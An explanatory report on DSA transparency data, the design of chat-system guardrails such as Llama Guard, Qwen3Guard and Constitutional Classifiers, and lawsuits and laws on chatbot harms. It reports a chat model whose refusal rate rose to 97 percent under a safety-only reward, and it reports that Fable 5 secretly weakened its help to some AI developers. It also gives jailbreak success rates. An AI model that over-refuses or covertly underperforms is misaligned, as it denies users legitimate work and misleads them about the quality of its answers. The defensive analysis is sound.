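The numbers of actions in the platforms' reports and in the database are fairly close for the Meta services and Pinterest, but YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as its database entries. Snapchat's database entries include nearly 1.8 million actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, while its report contains fewer than 3,000.

The contradictions about automation also remained. Facebook and Instagram still reported extensive automation without marking any statement as fully automated. Pinterest described 99 percent of its decisions in the database as only partially automated, but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report. X still entered nearly all its decisions as manual. In the study, X's database entries scored 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, while its report scored 4.67, the joint highest. The researchers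 suggest that separate teams produce the two.

Many entries were also late. The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but the median delay after a decision was about 31 days for X and nearly 18 for TikTok. Someone using the database to follow an election might not see most of these platforms' moderation decisions until after the vote.

The common format requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, and these results are especially odd. Facebook reported 100 percent accuracy, 96 percent precision and 52 percent recall, while Instagram's recall was 73 percent. If Facebook's recall figure is right, its software missed nearly half of the violations, and a proactive rate above 97 percent would not reveal that.

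YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content, which would mean that its software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. It also reported an accuracy of 98.9 percent. These figures are consistent if about 1.1 percent of the content broke the rules, but software that flagged nothing would then have had almost the same accuracy. It is more likely that YouTube used an unusual definition of recall than that its software found almost nothing, particularly as it reported a recall of 99.96 percent for adverts.

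Even the plausible figures are hard to compare. TikTok reported 94 percent recall, but a platform can measure its recall only if it also looks for violations in content that neither software nor users flagged. Testing the software only on flagged items overstates its recall. Facebook's lower figure of 52 percent could therefore reflect a more accurate test rather than worse software.

### Criticism and the Commission's response

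Critics argue that the database produces a huge volume of data but little insight. Trujillo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Groesch and colleagues whose title begins "Big data, small answers". *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, published by ITIF, a US technology think tank critical of EU regulation, makes a similar case using one day of statements from July 2024. Many platforms gave "scope of platform service" as the reason for a restriction, a label that could mean nudity, a forbidden product or the wrong language. Another category combined illegal speech with speech that was harmful but legal. ITIF wants separate categories, a clear statement of whether the content broke a law or only the platform's terms, and information on whether the platform also applied the decision outside the EU.

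One day is a small sample, but the objection about categories doesn't depend on the date. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms had based 99.8 percent of decisions on their terms of service. Some of the material in those decisions may also have been illegal, because a platform that removes an illegal threat under its own rule against threats can record it this way. The database therefore can't show how much lawful speech platforms remove, which many critics of the DSA want to know.

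The Commission responded to the inconsistent reporting by adopting standard templates in November 2024, and platforms have had to collect data for them since July 2025. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) describes a machine-readable format with 15 main categories of violation, broken down by country and month. The Commission also aligned the categories in the database with those in the reports so that people could check one against the other.

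This has partly worked, because researchers can now find contradictions with software instead of comparing documents by hand. But a common format doesn't help if platforms disagree about what "fully automated" means. In September 2026, the most common violation in the database was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is no more informative than the category ITIF complained about. The 2026 study recommends clearer definitions and automatic checks that would reject faulty reports before publication, though neither would show whether the platforms' decisions were correct. The checks would be easier to introduce, since software can spot a missing language or an impossible total.

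### Figures that would let an outsider judge a platform

Most of the figures an outsider needs come from samples that a large platform already takes or could take. An independent auditor should be able to relabel part of each sample.

- Prevalence by views for each policy and major language, with the margin of error and a note of any change in method.
- Recall for each policy, estimated from a random sample that includes content nobody flagged.
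- The number of removals and account bans for each policy and major language, with the precision of each. Together these give the number of wrongful decisions.
- The number of views that violating content received before the platform acted, including the worst cases as well as the median.
- The share of decisions that software made without a person, under one published definition, with separate error rates for software and people.
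- The number of appeals and reversals, alongside the error rate in a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

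## Building moderation into a chat system

A chat system has to check both what a user types and what the company's model writes in reply. The tools come largely from social networks: written rules, classifiers, thresholds and a choice of actions. But a chat system usually has a second or less to decide, and normally only one person sees the answer, so nobody else can report a bad one.

### One exchange, step by step

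Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The system combines the question with any other material the chat model will read, such as the earlier conversation, uploaded files and search results. A guardrail model scores all of this in an input check. The question mentions danger but has an ordinary purpose, so a good check lets it through.

The chat model then writes its answer. Its developer has trained it to decline some requests and handle others with care, so it will probably list the combinations to avoid and leave out anything that would help someone cause harm on purpose. An output check also screens the answer and can block it if it goes further than a warning. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes this layout, as well as products that check only the input or only the output.

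If either check flags something, the system has to choose an action.

| Action | What the user gets | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A refusal and no answer | Clear and serious violations |
| Replace | An answer without the unsafe passage, or a prepared text | Leaked personal data, or one bad passage in a useful answer |
| Warn | The answer with a caution | Lawful but risky activities |
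| Send to a safer model | An answer from a less capable model | Requests that are probably harmless but could do great damage if they are not |
| Show crisis help | Contact details for support services | Signs of suicide or self-harm |
| Review the account | Possibly nothing at first | Repeated flags or a credible threat |

Anthropic sends some requests to a safer model. When a classifier flags a biology request to its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic re-routes the request to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology and so could give less help to someone planning harm. The user sees a notice. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable 5's hidden reasoning instead of re-routing them.

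An answer from another model harms a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal does, so under the cost formula for platforms, the company can use a lower threshold for switching models than for blocking. Anthropic describes doing something similar with a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

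Crisis help needs its own category, because a plain refusal is a poor reply to someone who writes that they want to die. Under the guidelines for Meta's Llama Guard, an early guardrail model, any reply to such a person that lacks links to health resources counts as a violation, even if it is kind. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish classifier designed so that a self-harm flag leads to support resources instead of blocking. A guardrail that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't support this, because its output doesn't distinguish self-harm from other unsafe content.

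Account review is slower, so people can take part in it, and it can find patterns that no single message reveals. But, like counting strikes on a platform, it is harder on heavy users, so reviewers should look at what share of a user's requests were flagged and what those requests contained, not only the number of flags.

### Guardrails and trained behaviour

A refusal may come from the chat model itself or from a guardrail outside it, and the user often can't tell which. Developers train chat models to refuse, typically using judgements of good and bad answers made by people or another model. The chat model then assesses the request while writing the reply, so it can answer the harmless part of a question or ask what the user means. However, it produces no separate score, and changing its behaviour reliably may take more training.

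A guardrail scores text, compares the score with a threshold and logs the result. An operator can change the threshold the same day and can use the same guardrail with a chat model rented from another company. However, a guardrail requires extra computing and makes cruder decisions.

In Anthropic's tests, trained refusals alone often failed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. According to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against a model without guardrails and 4.4 percent against a model with them. The tests used only attacks, so they don't show how often trained refusals fail with ordinary users, though presumably it is far less often.

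An operator should record which layer produced each refusal. If users complain about refusals that come from the chat model, raising the guardrail's threshold will not help them.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI described its moderation classifier in August 2022, a few months before it launched ChatGPT, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper set out five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier was a small language model with eight outputs, one for each main category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). Much like a platform's hate policy, the definitions also listed what to allow, such as sex education and hateful words quoted in order to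 comment on them.

The main difficulty was finding examples. Only 0.04 percent of the prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats. The team therefore trained the classifier in a loop:

1. Take a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal information and score it with the current classifier.
2. Choose texts to label in three ways: some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
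3. Have people label them, train a new version and start again.

Choosing texts this way is called active learning. In an experiment with about 2,000 texts a round, it raised the share of texts involving self-harm from 0.09 percent under random sampling to 1.85 percent, or from about 2 to 37. The random part of the sample still matters, because the other two parts depend on what the current classifier already detects.

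Markov and colleagues also tested how well training on public text prepares a classifier for what people type into a language model. They scored each version of the classifier on real OpenAI traffic, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.06 |
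| The same plus 69,000 artificial examples | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled samples of OpenAI's traffic | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The public examples, including academic collections, were nearly useless for detecting self-harm content. Prompts tend to be much longer than tweets or comments, and many contain instructions and examples for the model. A team that reuses a platform's classifier in a chat system should therefore expect to reuse its categories and labelling process but collect new data.

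An earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence because it had learned to associate the words with abuse. To correct this, OpenAI used templates to create artificial examples that paired insults with groups of people in some sentences and with objects in others, so that the classifier had to learn the combination of insult and target. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. About 95 percent of the training samples were in English, and OpenAI had not yet tested other languages rigorously.

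### Llama Guard and rules in the prompt

A moderation classifier built for posts treats all text alike, but in a chat the same subject can be harmless in the question and harmful in the answer. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is criminal planning. They objected that Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft did not distinguish the user's messages from the chatbot's. These services also enforced fixed policies, and customers could not retrain them.

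Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters that makes this distinction through its instructions. Each request to it contains four things:

- the rules, as numbered categories with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
- whether to judge the user or the chatbot
- the conversation
- the form of the verdict, which is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the broken rules.

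An operator can replace Llama Guard's rules with its own and add a few examples, as with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard. To make the model follow the rules in its prompt rather than those it learned in training, Meta sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example's prompt and changed the correct verdict to "safe". The operator can also use the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold.

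The original model had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some categories had few examples. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's staff labelled, 3,915 concerned criminal planning but only 89 concerned suicide and self-harm, and Meta kept a quarter of the whole set for testing. The model accepts new rules in its prompt but may not apply them well.

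The third version of Llama Guard follows a list of 14 hazards from the industry group MLCommons, ranging from violent crimes to the abuse of tools that execute code. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, this version handles eight languages and assesses any answer it receives in the context of the prompt. A shared list makes it easier to swap one guardrail model for another. It also includes categories with no close equivalent on a social network, such as code execution.

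### Qwen3Guard's three levels and running checks

Operators disagree about borderline content, but a guardrail that labels everything either safe or unsafe applies the same judgment for all of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a guardrail with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. Operators can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A homework helper for children might use strict mode, while a tool for crime novelists might use loose mode.

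The Qwen Team created the third label by training pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter than the other. When the two disagreed about a text, the team labelled it controversial. The label therefore marks texts near a classifier's boundary, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about. Wróbel and colleagues measured human disagreement more directly by collecting over 60,000 ratings of 6,885 Polish texts. They trained their classifier to predict the share of volunteers who would put a text in each category.

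The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of model. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 69 percent in strict mode and 81 percent in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set with stricter rules, its F1 is 91 percent in strict mode and 76 percent in loose mode.

Qwen3Guard comes in two forms. The generative form reads a complete text and writes a verdict. The streaming form checks an answer while the chat model is writing it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores each new token of the answer. The streaming form flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so that a single such token doesn't end the conversation.

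Training the streaming version required knowing where an answer becomes unsafe, which people find hard to mark, so the Qwen Team automated the labeling. It cut an unsafe answer off after each token and had several models continue it. The team marked the first token at which at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe already. The second condition matters because a harmless opening can easily lead to a harmful continuation.

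Checking an answer as it appears lowers F1 by about two points on average, because the classifier must work without the rest of the text. In 813 answers where people had marked the first bad sentence, the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence nearly 86 percent of the time. Detection was slower when the text included the model's reasoning before the answer, with about two thirds of those cases caught within the first 128 tokens.

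The Qwen Team also used the generative form to train a chat model, so the guardrail shaped the model's behaviour directly. When the only reward was a verdict of "safe", the chat model's safety score rose from 65 to 100 percent, but its refusal rate rose from 13 to 97 percent because refusals were always judged safe. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the safety score reached 98 percent with a refusal rate of 5 percent, though a second judge rated only 87 percent of those answers safe. A chat model trained this way can also inherit the guardrail's blind spots, so checking it with the same guardrail gives less independent protection than it appears to.

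### GLiGuard's single pass

Llama Guard and the generative Qwen3Guard write their verdicts one token at a time, although they only have to choose from a short list. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and generates no text. The operator puts the names of the possible labels in front of the text, and the model scores them all in a single pass. The labels cover the safety of the prompt and of the answer, whether the answer is a refusal, 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak.

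GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the largest Qwen3Guard. On the same hardware, it took 26 milliseconds to judge a short text and 73 to judge one of about 1,000 tokens, while the larger model took 426 and 486 milliseconds. Its average F1 was 1 point lower on prompts and 1.4 points lower on answers. It did much worse on a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and its developers list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to fix.

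Simple rules combine the scores. For example, a prompt counts as unsafe if GLiGuard finds any kind of harm in it, even if the general safety score was fine. This rule raised F1 by about 4 points on a set of plainly dangerous prompts but lowered it by 4 points on OpenAI's more permissive set. An extra check that can block content catches more violations but also flags more permitted content.

### Constitutional Classifiers

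Anthropic built its guardrails for the narrower purpose of keeping its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to restrict. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but not obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for every rule. The researchers then had software translate and rephrase them, added harmless texts from contractors, and trained two classifiers on the result. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples instead of waiting for people to label real ones.

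One classifier read the user's input. The other read the answer and estimated after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. On live traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent.

Both figures are high for a large service. If users send 100 million requests a day, 0.38 percent is 380,000 extra refusals. Some may have been justified, but requests for help with such weapons are presumably very rare, so most were probably mistakes.

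For the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer in light of the question. This caught more but took 50 percent more computation to run. They made up for the increase by adding a lightweight first stage that screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious.

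In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chat model already computes as it writes. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which averaged the probe's score with a larger classifier's. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the average is more accurate than either score alone. A company can use a probe only if it runs the chat model itself, because providers of rented models don't normally share the internal numbers.

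| Design | Requests refused on live traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, then exchange classifier | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run its model Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87 percent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the older design in the table, which the researchers set up for comparison, refused only 0.073 percent, so the fall from that design is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The saving in computing is much clearer than the new layout's effect on refusals, because much of the 87 percent fall probably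 came from better thresholds and training.

The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background without blocking anything. Any operator can use this method to find out how many people a guardrail would inconvenience before turning it on. However, the figure applies to only one narrow subject. A guardrail that also covers hate, self-harm and sexual content has many more borderline cases, so it will probably refuse more requests.

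### Where hash matching still applies

Hash matching works on images uploaded to a chat just as it does on a social network. If a user uploads a known child abuse image and asks the chatbot to describe or alter it, the system can recognise the file, refuse the request and make the report that US law requires of providers. It should check the original upload, before any cropping or editing. Chat companies can also use the shared databases that platforms built, such as the one run by GIFCT, which Anthropic has joined.

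A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match against, so the system needs classifiers for both the request and the finished picture. The picture needs its own check because an image generator can produce something inappropriate from a harmless prompt. The system can normally check the whole picture before showing it, which is harder with a text answer that appears word by word.

Once someone has identified a generated image as abusive, the company can use its hash, a digital fingerprint, to recognise the image in later uploads, and can share the hash so that social networks can find copies. Hashes are much less useful for conversation, because people rarely type the same harmful request in the same words.

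### Choosing a design

An input check can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it has to work from a prediction of what the answer will be. Suppose 10,000 users ask borderline questions and the chat model would answer 9,900 of them safely. Blocking every borderline question would prevent 100 bad answers but also refuse 9,900 users who would have received safe ones. An accurate output check would block only the 100 bad answers. The Qwen Team found that public test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers, and suspects that some of their creators trust the chat model to reply safely while others prefer to stop risky questions early. For a chatbot that only produces text, the output check is usually more valuable. An input check matters more when the system can act on what it reads, such as by sending emails or running code, because harm may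 occur before there is an answer to check.

Waiting for the complete answer gives the check the most information but can leave the user looking at an empty screen. If a chat model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. A system that releases the text in blocks of 32 tokens holds each block for about 0.6 seconds, plus the time the check takes. This can require a lot of computation if the guardrail model rereads everything each time. For a 960-token answer in 30 blocks, it would read 14,880 tokens, or 15.5 times the length of the answer. Streaming classifiers avoid this by keeping their earlier calculations. An encoder like GLiGuard can't easily do so, because each new word changes its calculations for all the others, so it suits complete texts better.

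Checks that run while an answer is being generated also have more chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains in its comparison of streaming methods that an answer counts as unsafe if the check triggers at any point. If each token of a harmless 1,000-token answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a flag, about 9.5 percent of such answers would be flagged. To reduce such false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens, and the Qwen Team requires two flags in a row. The software that delivers the text needs testing too. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its system, a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

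How much of the conversation a moderation system should read depends on what it is looking for. An answer such as "take two with food" means something different after a question about a toddler than after one about an adult's vitamins. Signs of a crisis may also build up over many messages, none of which would be worrying on its own. But reading more takes longer and includes text the user did not write. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover saved memory, files and search results, so a web page that the chatbot opened can trigger a block. The user then needs to know what caused the block, because rewording the question won't help.

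A slower guardrail is sometimes the better choice because it is more accurate. An input check can run while the chat model prepares its reply, so a check that takes 400 milliseconds adds no delay if the model needs 500 to produce its first word. Output checks do delay the reply, and the best compromise is usually a fast first stage followed by a slower second one. This works only if the first stage misses very little, because the second checks only what the first flags.

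One general guardrail model is simpler to run than several narrow ones. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that checks text, images, video and audio, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can detect a hostile tone that would be missing from a transcript, or a danger that is only apparent across a sequence of video frames. However, it was still poor at detecting toxic speech in recordings, with an F1 below 50 percent on one test, and writing out the reasoning takes time.

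Narrow models can be better at their own task. On real Polish prompts, the smaller version of Bielik Guard had a precision of 78 percent, compared with 32 percent for an older Polish classifier of the same size trained partly on translated examples. The advantage seems to come from local data as much as from the narrow focus. A narrow model can also have its own threshold and action, as Anthropic's biology classifiers do. But false positives add up. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.05 percent of harmless requests could together flag as many as 0.5 percent. Most operators could reasonably use one general model and add narrow ones only for harms that need special data or a special response.

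### What carries over from platforms

| | Social platform | Chat system | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A user | A user, then the company's own model | Categories of harm, with separate rules for requests and answers |
| Public or private | Often public | Normally one reader | Classifiers, but not reports from other users |
| Time available | Seconds to days, with later removal possible | Often under a second, and the user can't unread an answer | A cheap check first and a slower one for what it flags |
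| Context | The post, its thread and the account's history | The conversation, files and search results, but often little about the user's purpose | Judging the subject, the act and the purpose separately |
| Who may be harmed | Readers and the people whom a post targets | The user, or outsiders who never see the conversation | Thresholds based on the cost of each mistake |
| Notice | In the EU, a statement of reasons | A refusal, a notice of a switch, or nothing | Naming the rule and the role of software |
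| Appeal | A complaint to the platform and, in the EU, an outside body | Rewording the request; sometimes a feedback button or form | Rechecking a random sample of decisions |

The loss of outside reports has the largest practical effect. On a platform, reports reveal violations that the software missed and create a pool of posts in which violations are common. In a chat, a user who asked for harmful instructions and got them has no reason to report it. The operator must therefore search all traffic, where false positives are a bigger problem because violations are rare. It must also sample private conversations to find out what it missed, which is more intrusive than sampling public posts. OpenAI masked personal information in its samples, and Anthropic used contractors' texts instead of customers' conversations as the harmless examples for its first Constitutional Classifiers.

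Chat systems can also moderate without telling users, much as platforms do when they rank a post lower. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help to some people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, it promised to make these cases visible by switching to another model and showing a notice, according to a company statement reposted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Hidden reductions in quality are arguably more harmful in a chat than hidden downranking is on a platform, which leaves the post itself intact, because a user may make a bad decision based on a weakened answer.

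Rewording a blocked request is quicker than any platform's appeal and is enough for many people, but it doesn't help a biologist whose ordinary work resembles what the guardrail is built to detect. Anthropic lets users report a mistaken flag with a feedback command or button, and offers an appeal form for requests made through its programming interface. It uses the reports to adjust its classifiers, which may help later users more than the person who complained. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can edit it. Anthropic charges for some flagged requests even when the block comes before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so users flagged by mistake may be charged too.

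### Whether this is content moderation

People who build guardrails also use the term "moderation". OpenAI named its service "Moderation", and Zaratiana and colleagues call their subject "LLM content moderation". Inan and colleagues prefer "input-output safeguard", but they also describe judging prompts and judging answers as two content moderation tasks.

It makes sense to call guardrails automated content moderation because they fit its working definition, in that they classify content under written rules and trigger an action. They also use the same categories as platforms and make the same kinds of mistake. The name draws attention to questions platforms have faced for years, such as who wrote the rules, whether users can see them and how someone can challenge a decision. The term "safety filter" can make a disputed choice about what people may read sound like a technical precaution.

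The argument against calling this moderation is that the word normally means governing what other people say. A company that blocks its own model's answer is acting more like a publisher editing a draft, or a manufacturer inspecting a product before sale, than a platform removing a user's post. The word may suggest that the company merely hosts the answer, when the company built the model that generated it and could have trained that model differently. It could also lead people to expect the legal protections that hosts have for users' posts, which probably do not cover a company's own output.

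The comparison with a manufacturer has limits too. Users direct what a chat model writes, often for a novel, a speech or a post of their own, so blocking an answer can restrict their expression as well as the company's. They also have an interest in receiving lawful information.

"Content moderation" fits the input check fairly well, because the software classifies what a user wrote. "Output filtering" is more accurate for the output check, because it makes clear that the company is blocking its own system's words. A refusal the chat model learned in training is neither, because no separate software classifies the text. A company that publishes figures on its chat system should count the three separately, because a single total for "moderated conversations" would mix decisions about users' words with decisions about its own system's words.

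## Deciding what a chat system's guardrails must block

A chat system's rules, like a platform's, come from law, company policy and commercial goals. Most online-safety law concerns what users post, so it offers less guidance to chat companies than to platforms. Chat companies therefore choose much of what their guardrails block, though new statutes and a growing number of lawsuits are starting to limit that choice.

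### Laws written for users' posts

Platform law is usually written for cases where one person posts something, a company stores it and somebody else complains. The company's duty to act begins with the complaint, and removing the post ends most of the harm. In a chat, the company's model writes the text and usually only one person reads it. Deleting the answer afterwards does little for that person, and it doesn't stop the model from giving someone else the same advice in different words.

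Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, may not cover a chatbot's answers. It applies to information provided by "another information content provider", and it counts anyone who helped to create the information, even in part, as a provider. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that description. The counter-argument is that the user's prompt and other people's writing shaped the answer, and that courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites. Courts have not settled which answers are protected, but protection is easiest to defend when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page and hardest when it gives personal advice.

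Two early cases left the question unanswered. In one, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. According to Ballard Spahr's *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024), OpenAI argued that the user knew the answer was false and that its terms warned of such errors. OpenAI won in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

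The second case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In 2025 the judge only declined to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented the boy's mother, summarises the decision more broadly, as a finding that the output was not protected speech because no human intended it. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the question. Until one does, a company that assumes it is immune when it sets its guardrails is taking a large risk.

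### The lawsuits over self-harm

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of these suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12, probably because the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), left one case out for the time being. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They mostly argue that the product was badly designed, so they don't have to ask the court to treat OpenAI as the publisher of particular sentences.

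The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that the system never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by bypassing its safeguards. If both accounts are true, the classifier worked, but its flags never triggered a stronger action. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

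The flags also matter legally because they record what the company could have known. In another case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence would be harder to make about a user whom a classifier had flagged repeatedly. A company could conclude that it is safer to log less, much as a host that loses its immunity when it learns of illegal posts has a reason not to look for them. A court would remove that incentive if it treated the lack of a detection system as a design defect.

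In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about overlap with the state cases, so it gives little indication of whether OpenAI is liable. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

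State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general filed coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other users its products were safe when they were not. They allege that users can easily get round the guardrails, that OpenAI released models with too little safety testing, and that the models flatter users to keep them engaged. Section 230 is less likely to block these suits because they are consumer-protection claims about the company's own statements. For the same reason, a company should not advertise a guardrail as more effective than its test results show.

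None of these rulings decides whether OpenAI is responsible for a death. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from late 2026, the families in the San Francisco cases are still finding out whether the law can hold the company accountable.

### Companion-chatbot laws

California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, without waiting for the courts. The law came into force in January 2026 and covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and most video game characters. The law probably covers general assistants like ChatGPT, because many people use them for company as well as for work.

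An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to crisis services, and the operator must publish it. Other states have passed related laws with different requirements.

| Law | What a guardrail has to do |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Detect suicidal thoughts and show crisis contacts; for known minors, also prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions that they engage in sexual conduct |
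| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |
| Illinois, therapy law (2025) | Stop a product that offers therapy from treating people without a licensed professional |

California and New York also require reminders that the user is talking to software. These need a timer rather than a classifier.

SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like a platform's count of removals, that figure will be hard to interpret. It can rise because more users are in distress or because the company has cautiously lowered its threshold for making a referral.

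The extra duties for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. A separate California law, AB 1043, is designed to reduce this problem by requiring operating systems and app stores to pass on a user's age bracket to app developers from January 2027. The law treats developers that receive this information as knowing the user's age bracket.

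### ChatGPT's designation in the EU

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first generative AI service to enter the law's strictest tier. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, counting only people who used ChatGPT's search function.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that accepts queries on any subject and covers, in principle, the whole web. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web. It is unclear how far the new duties cover the many conversations that involve no search.

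Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. By that comparison, the designation might not cover ordinary chat. But the DSA also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and they argue that the chat function may count as one. This reading seems more practical, since the same model writes answers with and without search, and a user may not notice when it has searched.

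The designation requires OpenAI to undergo the same yearly risk assessments and audits as the largest platforms, covering matters such as minors' safety, mental well-being and elections, but it does not list answers to block. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that OpenAI must also assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. This could become nearly continuous work for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Outside researchers will be able to request data on the risks, including how well the guardrails work.

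The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks the law, whoever wrote it, so the risk assessment can include the model's own answers. Hosts and online platforms must also send a statement of reasons and handle appeals, but ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself extend these duties to it. A user whose question is blocked by a guardrail may therefore have no right to an explanation, even though the system is audited.

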